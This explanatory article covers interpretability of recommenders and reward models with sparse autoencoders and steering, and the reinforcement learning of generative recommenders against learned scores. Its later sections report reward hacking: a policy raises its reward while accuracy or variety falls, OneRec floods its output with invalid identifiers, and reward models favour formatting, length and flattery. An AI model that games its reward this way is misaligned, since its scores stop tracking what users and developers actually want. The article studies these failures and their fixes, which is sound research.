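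The individual numbers inside a recommender are hard to interpret. A recommender typically condenses a user's history into a *state*, h, which is a list of twenty to a few thousand numbers, and represents item i by another list, eᵢ, of the same length. The simplest score is the dot product h·eᵢ, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If you rotate all the users' lists and all the items' lists in the same way, every entry changes but every score stays the same, so nothing in training favors putting horror films in the seventh entry and comedies in the twelfth. A list of 64 numbers also has to record far more than 64 things about people's tastes, so each entry ends up mixing several of them.

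In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) measured how closely individual numbers in a film recommender's 64-number internal state matched genres. For each of 19 genre labels, they found the number that correlated with it best. These best correlations averaged only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Rewriting the state as sparse features

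The sparse autoencoder that Movva, Peng and colleagues used to find patterns in texts can also rewrite a recommender's state, as a longer list in which most numbers are zero. Its *encoder* multiplies the state by a learned matrix W, adds a list of constants c, and sets negative results to zero:

a = max(0, Wh + c)

Each entry aⱼ is the *activation* of one feature. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the state from the active features:

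ĥ = b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the *direction* of feature j, a list as long as the state, which the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's activation. The list b is the same for every input. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activations, which keeps a feature at zero unless it reduces that error enough to outweigh the penalty. Some autoencoders instead keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

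Increasing the strength of the penalty, λ, leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Klenitskiy and colleagues used 2,048 features and put the rebuilt state back into the recommender. They measured the loss in the recommender's accuracy by NDCG, which gives more credit the nearer the right item is to the top of the list. With λ at 0.1, about 102 features were active at a time, the reconstruction captured 96 per cent of the variation in the states, and NDCG fell from 0.100 to 0.098. With λ at 0.3, nine features were active, the reconstruction captured only 68 per cent of the variation, and NDCG fell to 0.087. The features matched genres best with λ at 0.1.

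Nothing in the training refers to genres, so the analyst has to name the features afterwards, usually by listing the items or users that activate a feature most and looking for what they have in common. If the items have labels, the analyst can also check whether the feature is active on most items with a given label and few without it.

### From a feature to a score

Suppose h is the last state that the recommender computes, and the score is h·eᵢ. Replacing h with its reconstruction gives

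s(u,i) ≈ b·eᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼ(u) (dⱼ·eᵢ)

so feature j adds aⱼ(dⱼ·eᵢ) to the score. The activation depends on the user, and dⱼ·eᵢ depends on the item. If dⱼ·eᵢ is 0.5 and the feature has an activation of 2 for one user in a hundred, it adds 0.01 to the item's average score. A feature with a dⱼ·eᵢ of 0.1 and an activation of 1 for everybody adds ten times as much.

The autoencoder can also rewrite the items' lists instead of the users' states. Feature j then adds aⱼ(i)(h·dⱼ), where aⱼ(i) is its activation on the item. Averaging over users gives the item mean:

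m(i) ≈ h̄·b + Σⱼ aⱼ(i) (h̄·dⱼ)

with h̄ as the average state. The number h̄·dⱼ is how much one unit of feature j raises an item's average score, which is close to what an analyst of content wants to know.

A reward model for a language model is simpler still. It usually multiplies its last state by one fixed *read-out* vector r and adds a constant, so feature j adds aⱼ(r·dⱼ) to the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, points out that an analyst can rank all the features by r·dⱼ without running the reward model on any text, though Nadaf had not yet tried this. *IR³* (2026) builds a "reward scorecard" from the same sum of feature contributions.

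Ranking models like X's need one more step, because their score is a weighted sum of probabilities. If each prediction head applies its own read-out vector rₖ and then squeezes the result into a probability pₖ, feature j adds aⱼ(dⱼ·rₖ) to the log-odds of behaviour k. For small contributions, its effect on the score is roughly

Σₖ wₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) aⱼ (dⱼ·rₖ)

For example, a feature that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a reply raises a reply probability of 0.03 by about 0.003. With X's August weight of 5, this adds about 0.015 to the score.

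These formulas work only for the last state. If the autoencoder is applied to an earlier state, later layers may amplify a feature, cancel it or combine it with others, so the analyst has to change the feature's activation, run the rest of the model and compare the scores. This is called *steering*. The analyst can make the change by adding (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)dⱼ to the original state, where a′ⱼ is the new activation. Replacing the state with an altered reconstruction would also introduce the reconstruction error.

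Nadaf's experiments show how different the two kinds of measurement can be. Nadaf took two reward models for language models, each with 64 components, and calculated what each component adds directly to the score. Nadaf then replaced each component's output with its output for a worse answer and re-ran the model. The rank correlation between a component's direct contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one comparison, a component in the final layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing one in the first layer had the largest effect, 30.3 points. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, even though that output adds little to the score directly. The averages come from only six comparisons, and the components were parts of the network rather than sparse features, so the results don't show how large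 the gap would be for features.

### Horror films, Hannibal Lecter and women's shoes

Three other studies apply sparse autoencoders to recommenders: *Opening the Black Box* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025), *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026), and *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026).

| Study | Recommenders | Data | What the autoencoder rewrites | Source of feature names |
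|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | GPTRec, BERT4Rec | MovieLens-20M, Music4All | State after the first of three layers | Genre labels |
| Ahmadov and Mansoury | SASRec | MovieLens-1M, Last.fm | Final user state | Invented users |
| Spišák and colleagues | ELSA, MultVAE | MovieLens-25M, Million Song Dataset | Compressed user history | Tags written by users |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Amazon Fashion | Item lists | A language model reading product metadata |

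GPTRec, BERT4Rec and SASRec predict the next item in a user's sequence of choices. ELSA and MultVAE compress everything a user has chosen into a state, then expand that state into a score for every item. Matrix factorisation learns one list of numbers per user and one per item. All six learned only from records of who chose what, without any item content.

Even so, many features match content. In GPTRec, the best feature for each film genre had an average correlation of 0.44 with that genre, more than twice the average for the best raw entries. Horror reached 0.71 and science fiction 0.64, while drama and crime stayed near 0.3. Features also correlated more strongly than raw entries in BERT4Rec (0.29 against 0.14) and on music (0.32 against 0.16). This is probably not mainly because searching 2,048 features gives more chances of a good match than searching 64 entries, since the average correlation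 hardly changed once the autoencoder had more than 256 features.

Some of the features were more specific than any genre label. Klenitskiy and colleagues found one for Japanese animation that was mostly inactive on other animated films, one for the *Star Wars* series and one for films from the 1980s. For pop music, however, one of the raw entries matched the genre much better than any feature did, because each feature covered only part of the genre. If a feed's angry posts were split between many features in this way, no single feature would show how much anger adds to the score.

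Spišák and colleagues named features by passing each film through the encoder as if it were the only film a user had watched, then comparing the activations with the film's tags. "Quentin Tarantino" was among the tags with the most distinctive activations in all three autoencoders they examined. "Boring" was the least distinctive in two of them. This isn't surprising, since people call all sorts of films boring, but it suggests that judgments of quality may be harder to find inside a recommender than directors are.

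The fashion recommender's features were less clear. Alfasi and colleagues rewrote its lists of 20 numbers as 50 features, using an autoencoder trained to rebuild each list from the first five features, then from the first ten, and so on. This training pushes the early features towards general patterns. A language model labelled most of the first 22 features simply as clothing, shoes and jewellery, while later ones had labels such as women's clothing or types of footwear. The study measured a feature's coherence by checking whether the items that activate it lie close together in the recommender's space, which gives little information about what the items are. One of the features labelled as women's clothing had among the lowest coherence scores.

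Ahmadov and Mansoury looked for features that track popularity rather than content. They made two copies of each user's history, replacing every item with a random popular item in one and a random unpopular item in the other. They counted a feature as a popularity feature if it was much more active for the popular copy than for the unpopular one. This method works without item labels, and an analyst could apply it to a feed by inventing some histories of replies to angry posts and others of replies to calm posts.

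### What steering changed

In GPTRec, raising the activation of the science fiction feature to 2 brought several new science fiction films into one user's recommendations, and raising it to 5 filled the list with them. Setting the feature to −2 removed all the science fiction from another user's list. Klenitskiy and colleagues steered five genre features. Across all test users, each feature changed its genre's share of recommendations in the expected direction. Accuracy and the variety of recommendations mostly fell by less than 10 per cent for settings between −2 and 2, but could fall sharply above 5 or below −5.

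Ahmadov and Mansoury turned down the features linked to popular items and turned up those linked to unpopular ones. As a control, they added random noise to the activations. The table shows the results when they changed all 4,096 features. They define long-tail coverage as the share of recommendations that go to unpopular items. The Gini index is 0 if all items get equal exposure and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it.

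| Data | Version | NDCG | Long-tail coverage | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Unchanged | 0.117 | 0.492 | 0.749 |
| MovieLens-1M | Steered | 0.111 | 0.624 | 0.668 |
| MovieLens-1M | Random noise | 0.111 | 0.549 | 0.739 |
| Last.fm | Unchanged | 0.625 | 0.872 | 0.586 |
| Last.fm | Steered | 0.604 | 0.915 | 0.483 |
| Last.fm | Random noise | 0.602 | 0.863 | 0.588 |

Steering reduced accuracy by 5 per cent on films and 3 per cent on music, about as much as noise did, and spread exposure much more evenly. The noise control is useful because almost any disturbance to a recommender may bring up less popular items. With only 2,048 features changed on MovieLens, noise raised long-tail coverage slightly more than steering did, but it also reduced accuracy more.

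Spišák and colleagues steer by mixing a user's normalised activations with a chosen feature, in proportions 1 − α and α. For a fan of classic Hollywood films, boosting the "love story" feature at α = 0.15 brought up *Titanic* but also *Casablanca*. With ELSA, mild steering moved recommendations towards the chosen tag and kept them relevant. With MultVAE, one of the two ways of choosing the feature failed completely because it had matched many different tags to the same features, and the other did worse than it had with ELSA. The test was favourable to steering because the researchers hid a random fifth of each user's choices from the recommender, then steered towards the tag that stood out most among the hidden items.

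ELSA's states kept 94 per cent of the original NDCG when rebuilt from 32 active features, and 87 per cent when rebuilt from eight. Training the autoencoder to preserve the angles between states instead of the distances raised the 32-feature result to 97 per cent. The same change made results on MultVAE much worse, so a method that works on one recommender may need different training on another.

In the fashion study, multiplying the activations of six women's fashion features by 1.5 raised the share of women's products from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them lowered it to 52 per cent. Each change amounts to half a product in a list of 50. The effect may be small because Alfasi and colleagues steered the users' representations with an autoencoder that had learned only from items. They don't report how much the steering reduced accuracy. They also compare the rebuilt lists' accuracy only with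 that of an ordinary autoencoder, so how much the rebuilding itself reduced accuracy is unknown too.

### Do the features explain what scores high?

Steering shows that a feature can affect recommendations, but not that it contributes much to the recommender's normal scores, especially when the effect appears at activations that real users rarely reach. For example, an activation of 5 for science fiction was higher than almost any in the data. To measure a feature's ordinary influence, an analyst would have to calculate its contribution at normal activations or set it to zero and re-run the model. Ahmadov and Mansoury come closest to this. Exposure became more even when they switched off popularity features and less even when they switched off the features for unpopular items. The other three studies chose their features by genre, tag or label, without first ranking them by how much they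 add to scores.

Any such ranking would miss the part of the score that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, (h − ĥ)·eᵢ. An autoencoder can capture 96 per cent of the variation in h and still lose the part that ranks a quarrel above a joke, because the reconstruction error counts all directions equally, whether or not they affect the score. *IR³* therefore adds a loss term for errors along the reward model's read-out vector. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly trains its autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions. An analyst can also check for this loss by ranking the same pool of posts with the original and rebuilt states and comparing the top posts.

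The names given to features can also mislead. In ELSA, one feature was the best match for the tags "Ralph Fiennes", "Anthony Hopkins", "Edward Norton", "FBI" and "Hannibal Lecter". The tags go together because these actors appear in films about Lecter, a fictional serial killer. An analyst who could choose names only from a list of actors might conclude that the recommender had a feature for Edward Norton. Another feature was the best match for "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi". Spišák and colleagues think this is partly because the first *Star Wars* film is so popular. It has all three tags and accounts for more than 0.6 per cent of all the tags in the data.

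Feature names can also mislead in reward models that read text. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts by comparing pairs of texts, then added each direction to one reward model's internal state. All six raised the score, including confidence and hedging, which are near opposites. But when Nadaf compared actual answers, the same reward model scored the confident versions lower. Nadaf tested only two such pairs, but the result suggests that the direction called "confidence" contains something else that the reward model scores highly.

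GPTRec takes in no content, so its horror feature represents horror fans' viewing habits rather than anything in the films themselves. For films, the difference may not matter much. But on a social feed, a feature that was most active on angry posts might reflect a group of users who reply to the same few accounts, whatever the tone. The matched pairs from the previous section would help check this. If the feature is just as active on calm posts by the same authors, it probably doesn't represent anger.

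It is also unclear how often an analyst needs sparse features. If items are labelled, a simpler option is a *linear probe*, a classifier trained to predict a label from the state. Klenitskiy and colleagues' probe had an average genre correlation of 0.7, compared with 0.44 for the features. Steering with the probe's direction worked about as well as steering with the features for science fiction, action and fantasy, better for children's films and worse for westerns. Ahmadov and Mansoury compared their steering method with a formula that divides each item's score by a factor that grows with its popularity. The formula did about as well when accuracy stayed near its original level, and steering did better only when they accepted a larger loss of accuracy. The advantage of sparse features is that they can reveal attributes nobody has labelled, such as Japanese animation. For an attribute the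 analyst can already name, such as anger, a probe is the better place to start.

### Removing a pattern from a reward model

Developers of language models have begun to use internal directions to correct reward models as well as to inspect them. Their reward models read text, so a feature can represent wording or layout. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to Markdown, the markup for bold type, headings and lists. They generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in their Markdown, with one answer in each pair having none, and picked the ten features whose activation increased most strongly and consistently when the markup was present. One was active on the asterisks that mark bold type. Most candidate features were in the second to fourth layers of the network.

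As expected, setting the ten features to zero in six reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on pairs where the wrong answer had the better formatting. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when the right answer was better formatted, because the models could no longer use formatting to identify it. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on pairs with equal formatting, which are the best measure of side effects.

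The features don't have the same role in every reward model. Sun and colleagues found features in one model, Skywork, and removed them from another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 34 to 62 per cent on pairs where the wrong answer was better formatted, but it dropped from 92 to 54 per cent on pairs where the right answer was better formatted, and its overall accuracy fell.

Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary, because subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers left the models' accuracy close to chance. But they subtracted the same vector from every answer's state at several early layers, even if the answer had no formatting. A fairer comparison would remove only the part of the state, or of the read-out, that lies along that vector.

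Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, do this to the read-out vector without using an autoencoder. They take pairs of answers where the reward model gave the worse answer a higher score, average the differences between the two states, and scale the result to a length of one to get a direction v. They then edit the read-out:

r′ = r − α(r·v)v

When α is 1, moving an answer's state along v no longer changes its score, because r′·v = 0. If there are several directions, the method removes them all together. The rest of the reward model stays the same.

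Across eight reward models, the edit raised accuracy by 21.1 points on the faults it targeted, such as false claims of authority and missing caveats, 13.7 points more than retraining did. On other faults, five models improved and three got worse by up to 1.9 points. But the researchers chose an α between 1.1 and 2.5 for each model. When α is above 1, r′·v becomes negative, so the edited model lowers the score of answers that move along v instead of ignoring the movement. This helps on a test where such answers are always worse, but could reduce accuracy elsewhere. One model's accuracy on a separate set of mathematics questions fell from 36 to 29 per cent, while its accuracy on chat doubled.

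BiasReducer, a later method from some of the same researchers, brings back the autoencoder and shows a limit of the feature-to-score calculation. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, reserve one feature for each of several attributes, including length, confidence and flattery, and train it on labelled differences and rewritten answers. They then compare two directions to remove from the read-out. One is the feature's own decoder direction, dⱼ. The other is the covariance between the state and the feature's activation,

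C = Cov(h, aⱼ)

which also picks up whatever tends to change along with the attribute. Because Cov(r·h, aⱼ) = r·C, removing C completely from the read-out leaves scores with no linear relationship to the feature in the data used to estimate C.

On three tests of bias, removing decoder directions improved the average accuracy of five reward models by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Removing covariance directions improved it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. So a feature can add little to the score directly while other features carry much of the same attribute. Ranking features by aⱼ(r·dⱼ) alone would miss this, so an analyst should also check how the whole score varies with each feature. But if confident answers really are better on average, removing covariance directions also removes some of the credit they deserve.

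A developer could make the same edit to a ranking model by changing the read-out of one prediction head, for instance to stop a direction linked to quarrels from raising the reply prediction. A recommender that scores by h·eᵢ has no shared read-out, so the developer would have to remove the direction from the users' states or from the items' lists. In both cases, the edit would make the reply prediction less accurate if people do reply more to quarrels. Lowering the reply weight would not change the prediction, but it would also make friendly replies count for less.

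The effects of BiasReducer's edits carried over to language models trained with the edited reward model. Before training, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words. Training on the original reward model raised the average to 331 words, while training on the edited one raised it to 285. Another language model rated the quality of the answers at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward and 4.53 with the edited one. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edited reward again led to shorter and less flattering answers, and their quality was about the same.

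## What does a recommender learn when it is trained on the reward?

A recommender trained on a score can learn to recommend the kinds of content that score highly, just as Qwen3-4B wrote longer answers after training on an uncorrected reward model. An analyst can therefore study a score by training a recommender on it and comparing the recommendations before and after. The comparison may reveal a pattern that lists of top-scored items don't show, because training uses the score differently from sorting.

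### How the training works

A generative recommender has to write out an item's identifier. *Atomic IDs* give every item its own token, while *Semantic IDs*, which OneRec uses, describe it with a few codes from coarse to fine. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source recommender that uses Semantic IDs. It turns a product's title and description into a list of numbers, finds the closest of 256 reference lists, and records which one it was as the first code. It subtracts that reference list and repeats the procedure twice on what is left, with a new set of 256 reference lists each time. Three codes allow about 16.8 million combinations, and products with similar descriptions tend to share their first code.

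Training usually begins with records of what people chose. The recommender receives a user's past items in order, and training raises the probability that it generates the item the user chose next. This supervised training produces a working recommender, which reinforcement learning then adjusts. Researchers call the recommender at this stage the *policy*.

In each step of reinforcement learning, the policy takes one user's history and generates a group of items, often 16. MiniOneRec blocks codes that don't lead to a real item and uses a search method that keeps the 16 items different from one another. A reward function then gives each item a number, rₖ, which the training procedure standardises within the group, as OneRec's does:

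Aₖ = (rₖ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. If four items get rewards of 6, 4, 4 and 2, their values of A are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the policy more likely to recommend the item with reward 6 for this history, and less likely to recommend the item with reward 2. This procedure is called GRPO. Most versions also include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the supervised model that training started from.

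The simplest reward is 1 for the item that the user chose next and 0 for everything else. If none of the 16 items in a group is the one the user chose, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, whose method is called ReRe, therefore adds a penalty for wrong items. The penalties in a group add up to 1, and the largest go to the wrong items that the policy gave the highest probability.

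Developers can also take the reward from an existing recommender, such as SASRec. SASRec can score any product for any user, so every group contains some differences in score for the policy to learn from. Developers freeze SASRec, so its parameters stay the same while the policy trains on its scores. This is a *collaborative reward*, because SASRec was trained on many users' choices. It takes little compute and seems clearly better than a reward of 1 or 0.

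### Higher rewards, worse recommendations

The ReRe paper compares these rewards on two sets of Amazon reviews. The table gives NDCG for the top ten recommendations, with SASRec's own accuracy in the last row.

| Trained on | Industrial products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, plus the penalty | 0.126 | 0.076 |
| Right or wrong | 0.122 | 0.073 |
| SASRec's score | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| Similarity in meaning to the right item | 0.039 | 0.031 |
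| No policy: SASRec ranks the products | 0.081 | 0.037 |

The policy trained on SASRec's score was about half as accurate as SASRec, so it can't simply have copied SASRec's ranking. Its average reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets more reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. The drop may be so large because the policies in this comparison seem to have skipped the initial supervised training, which would leave them only the reward to learn from. Their results with the best reward match those of the version that skipped it.

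Kong and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ReRe, saw accuracy fall significantly when they replaced the penalty in MiniOneRec with SASRec's score. They suspected reward hacking too, but neither study examined which part of the score the policy was exploiting.

Two industry papers describe errors in the reward model. According to *OxygenREC-v2* (2026), a ranking model gives unreliable scores to outputs unlike its training data, so a policy can raise its score without recommending anything better. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Yao and Zou (2026) studied this problem at the Chinese retailer JD.com, where the ranking model learns only from items the platform showed. The ranking model's scores helped most when the policy was uncertain and the ranking model could distinguish the right item from the policy's wrong ones. On other examples,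 the scores made little difference or did harm.

A policy could also learn to make bad recommendations from a score that contains no errors. In the earlier example, the cookery video had a higher item mean than the chess video (0.5 against 0.18), although chess players scored chess higher. A policy that can't yet tell who plays chess will get a higher average reward by recommending cookery, so training will push it towards recommending cookery to everyone, including the chess players.

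### The same products for more people

Li and colleagues tested this possibility in November 2026. Six months earlier, *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of popularity bias under supervised training, had said that nobody had yet analysed how the bias arises under reinforcement learning.

They used Amazon data on beauty products (7,819 products and 15,750 test users) and on sports and outdoor goods (10,052 products and 19,679 test users). The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. After initial supervised training, they trained it for 400 steps with a frozen SASRec's scores as the reward, using 64 prompts per step and 16 generated products per prompt.

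The researchers then had the policy recommend ten products to each test user. They measured the *hit rate*, the share of users whose list contained the product they chose next, and counted how many different products came first in at least one list. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, training on SASRec's score cut the number of different first-place products from 1,317 to 837. The hit rate fell only from 8.51 to 8.43 per cent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss of variety.

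Li and colleagues call a fall of 30 per cent or more *exposure collapse*. It occurred on both datasets with both kinds of identifier, with falls of 36 to 80 per cent. Each cell in the table gives the number of different first-ranked products, followed by the hit rate. The results after reinforcement learning are averages of three runs.

| Reward | Beauty, Semantic IDs | Beauty, Atomic IDs | Sports, Semantic IDs | Sports, Atomic IDs |
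|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised start) | 1,317; 8.51% | 857; 8.99% | 840; 4.73% | 463; 4.87% |
| Random numbers | 1,313; 8.49% | 878; 9.02% | 840; 4.76% | 459; 4.85% |
| Right or wrong, plus penalty | 1,659; 8.76% | 953; 9.25% | 788; 4.95% | 406; 5.01% |
| SASRec's score | 837; 8.43% | 544; 8.88% | 169; 4.18% | 168; 4.96% |
| Item mean only | 32; 3.18% | 346; 8.16% | 15; 3.06% | 130; 4.40% |
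| Score minus item mean | 1,830; 8.13% | 829; 9.04% | 699; 4.33% | 266; 5.06% |
| The same, standardised | 1,915; 8.18% | 874; 9.03% | 1,652; 4.64% | 366; 5.13% |

Training on random numbers tests whether reinforcement learning narrows recommendations regardless of the reward. It changed the count by at most 21 products, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the collapse. The right-or-wrong reward broadened the recommendations on Beauty and narrowed them by 6 to 12 per cent on Sports. With Semantic IDs, training on this reward used a learning rate more than three times as high as for the others, so less aggressive policy changes don't explain why it avoided the collapse.

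SASRec's own rankings don't show the collapse either. When it ranked the whole catalogue for the same users, it put 3,407 different products first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. The contrast was even greater with another scorer, a "two-tower" model. It put 4,728 different Beauty products first when it ranked them directly, but a policy trained on its scores with Semantic IDs put only 502 first. An analyst who looked only at either scorer's top-ranked lists would have had no reason to expect such narrow recommendations.

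SASRec was also less accurate than the policy it was supposed to improve. When it ranked items directly, its hit rate on Beauty was 6.95 per cent, compared with 8.51 per cent for the Semantic ID policy before reinforcement learning. A less accurate model's scores may still contain useful information, but training on SASRec's scores could easily make the policy worse.

### Why sorting hides the item mean

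To find out what the policy was learning, Li and colleagues split each score into the item's mean, estimated from 4,000 users' histories, and the residual left after subtracting that mean. They then trained a separate policy on each part. The policy trained on the item mean put only 32 different products first across all 15,750 Beauty users. The one trained on the residual put 1,830 first, more than twice as many as the policy trained on the full score.

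In all four settings, the number of different first-ranked products rose each time the researchers reduced the item mean's contribution. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, for example, doubling the contribution left 358 different products, and halving it left 1,349. This is strong evidence that the item mean contributes to the collapse, though the tests don't show how much of the collapse it causes. In three of the four settings, removing the item mean still left fewer different products than the supervised start.

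The item mean does little harm in a direct ranking, probably because SASRec compares thousands of products for one user at a time. A product with a high mean has an advantage in every list, but for most users some other product has a residual large enough to beat it. The policy, by contrast, learns from 16 products at a time and uses the same parameters for all users. A high item mean pushes those parameters in the same direction for everyone. A residual pushes them in opposite directions for different users, so the policy can benefit from it only once it has learned to tell those users apart.

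Li and colleagues didn't test this mechanism directly, but their results fit it. After the policy was trained on the full score, the products it ranked first had higher item means than before. Larger training updates also made the collapse worse. With Atomic IDs on Beauty, the policy put 776 different products first at the lowest of three learning rates and 482 at the highest.

GRPO subtracts the group average, but this doesn't solve the problem because the average is taken over items for one user. A shampoo that scores well for everybody will still score above the average of almost any group. Removing the item mean requires averaging over users for one item. For the same reason, standardising each user's scores across the catalogue did not reliably help. With Semantic IDs on Beauty, it reduced the count further, from 837 to 699.

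Making the KL penalty ten times stronger made little difference, changing the count by at most about 23 products in any setting. The penalty discourages all change, whether from the item mean or the residual, and it was still small at this strength. In one of the gentler runs, the measure of change used in the penalty reached 0.47. Multiplied by the larger coefficient, 0.01, that is less than 0.005, while the values of A in a group are typically around 1. A much larger penalty would keep the policy closer to its start but also limit useful learning, as happened in the ReRe experiments at the highest settings.

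### Centring and standardising the reward

The policy trained on the residual uses what Li and colleagues call *per-item centring*. The reward is

r_c(u,i) = r(u,i) − m̂(i)

where m̂(i) is the estimated item mean. *Per-item standardisation* also divides by the standard deviation of the item's scores across users, σ̂(i), unless that is below a floor, s₀:

r_s(u,i) = [r(u,i) − m̂(i)] / max(σ̂(i), s₀)

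The floor stops the division from turning tiny differences into large rewards. As an example, we can add a knitting video to the cookery and chess example and set the floor at 0.1. One user in ten is a fan of the chess video, and one in ten is a fan of the knitting video.

| Video | Score for fans | Score for others | Item mean | Standard deviation | Centred reward, fans | Standardised reward, fans |
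|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 | +0.72 | +3.0 |
| Knitting | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.09 | +0.9 |

After centring, each video's average reward over all users is zero, so a policy that can't distinguish between users no longer benefits from showing everyone cookery. A policy that recommends chess to chess players still gets a reward of 0.72. Without the floor, the knitting video's standardised reward for its fans would also be 3.0, although they give it a score of only 0.15.

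The example also shows that centring can make recommendations worse. The knitting fans score cookery at 0.50 and knitting at 0.15, but after centring the policy gets a higher reward for recommending knitting. If a video has a high mean because it is good, subtracting the mean removes a sound reason to recommend it.

The effect on accuracy varied. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, centring lowered the hit rate from 8.43 to 8.13 per cent, so about 47 fewer users had the right product in their top ten. On Sports with Semantic IDs, training on the full score had already lowered the hit rate from 4.73 to 4.18 per cent, and standardisation raised it to 4.64. With Atomic IDs, both corrections gave slightly higher hit rates than the full score.

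Some users saw larger changes than these averages show. Among users whose next product was of middling popularity, between the 20th and 80th percentiles, training on the full score lowered the hit rate by 9 to 56 per cent, depending on the setting. Standardisation raised it to between 1.3 and 2.8 times what it was with the full score. On Beauty, though, both corrections lowered the hit rate for users whose next product was among the most popular.

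A developer might do better to avoid the collaborative reward. The right-or-wrong reward with its penalty had a higher hit rate than either correction in three of the four settings. With Atomic IDs, it also ranked a wider variety of products first. The corrections may be more useful where a platform needs a graded reward for items no user has yet chosen. An analyst could also adapt them to examine a score.

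### Finding the items responsible

To test whether a few products caused most of the difference between the full score and centring, Li and colleagues corrected only the products with the highest item means. They set a threshold and reduced each product's reward by the amount its mean exceeded that threshold. Correcting the top 1 per cent, 79 products on Beauty and 101 on Sports, recovered 27 to 44 per cent of the difference, measured by the number of different products ranked first. Correcting the top 10 per cent recovered 63 to 77 per cent, and correcting the top half recovered 91 to 99 per cent.

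This is perhaps the study's most useful result for someone who wants to know which content a score favours. An analyst could read 79 product pages, or label 79 posts, and look for what they have in common. If angry posts made up 8 per cent of a platform's posts but 40 per cent of those with the highest item means, a policy trained on the score would probably learn to recommend more angry posts. Li and colleagues counted products without labelling them, so they identified the part of the score that the policy exploited but not a kind of content.

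Estimating the means doesn't take many histories. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, 500 histories gave 1,823 different first-ranked products, and 4,000 gave 1,830. Correcting the reward early in training also seems to matter. A policy trained with a gradually introduced correction ended up with fewer different products than one trained with a constant partial correction of about the same average strength. A policy learns only from the items it generates, so once it has nearly stopped generating a product, it gets few chances to learn that some users would want it.

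Popularity, measured by how often people had interacted with a product, accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in SASRec's item means on Beauty and 67 per cent on Sports, so an item mean is not the same as popularity. Subtracting a popularity penalty from the score broadened recommendations, but less than either correction did. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, the penalty left 1,377 different products ranked first, with a hit rate of 8.52 per cent, so it spread exposure less than centring did but was more accurate.

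Exposing more products doesn't in itself serve users better. A recommender that chose Beauty products at random would put about 6,800 different ones at the top of users' lists, but its lists of ten would contain the right product for only about one user in 800. Li and colleagues also measured exposure by counting recommendations on stored data, without real users responding to them.

Training on the full score reduced the count with all four scorers the researchers tried, in all four settings. The count also fell with two language models of 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, although the larger model's 23 per cent fall was too small to qualify as collapse under the study's definition. It is unknown whether the same would happen on a social feed, with a much larger policy and new posts arriving every minute. A scorer that works from identifiers also couldn't give new posts reliable mean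 scores.

### Changing the reward of a deployed recommender

Kuaishou has trained a recommender, OneRec, on a learned reward and tested it with real users. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, OneRec handled about a quarter of the requests in the company's main apps in 2025. Its usual reward is a learned preference score, or P-Score, but Kuaishou also tried simpler rewards.

In one experiment, the only reward was the predicted view-through rate, a measure of how likely people are to watch a video. The table compares OneRec with Kuaishou's older system when OneRec generated 32 candidate videos at a time.

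| | Total watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | +1.62% | −4.18% |
| After reinforcement learning | +3.17% | −9.87% |

Before reinforcement learning, people spent about 6 per cent longer on each video than under the older system, calculated by dividing watch time by the number of videos viewed. Afterwards, they spent about 14 per cent longer. The policy may have learned to favour longer videos, although the figures don't include video lengths. With 512 candidates, however, reinforcement learning reduced the time spent on each video, as total watch time fell slightly and the number of videos viewed rose. The OneRec team warns that longer watch time doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations.

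The team also found what it calls slight reward hacking. Training on videos generated by the current policy instead of the pre-trained model raised the predicted view-through rate by 5.6 per cent. But the gain over the older system in time spent in the app grew only from 1.51 to 1.56 per cent, a difference too small to count as significant on Kuaishou. The P-Score gave more balanced results. Watch time, time in the app and videos viewed all rose by 0.17 to 0.71 per cent.

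Another experiment shows how literally a policy can learn a reward. OneRec doesn't block invalid identifiers, which match no video, and after reinforcement learning they made up more than half of its output. The team added a reward for valid identifiers, at first applying it only to the five most probable out of 128. Those five were soon always valid, but the share of valid identifiers among all 128 rose and then fell. When the team chose the five at random instead, the overall share reached 95 per cent.

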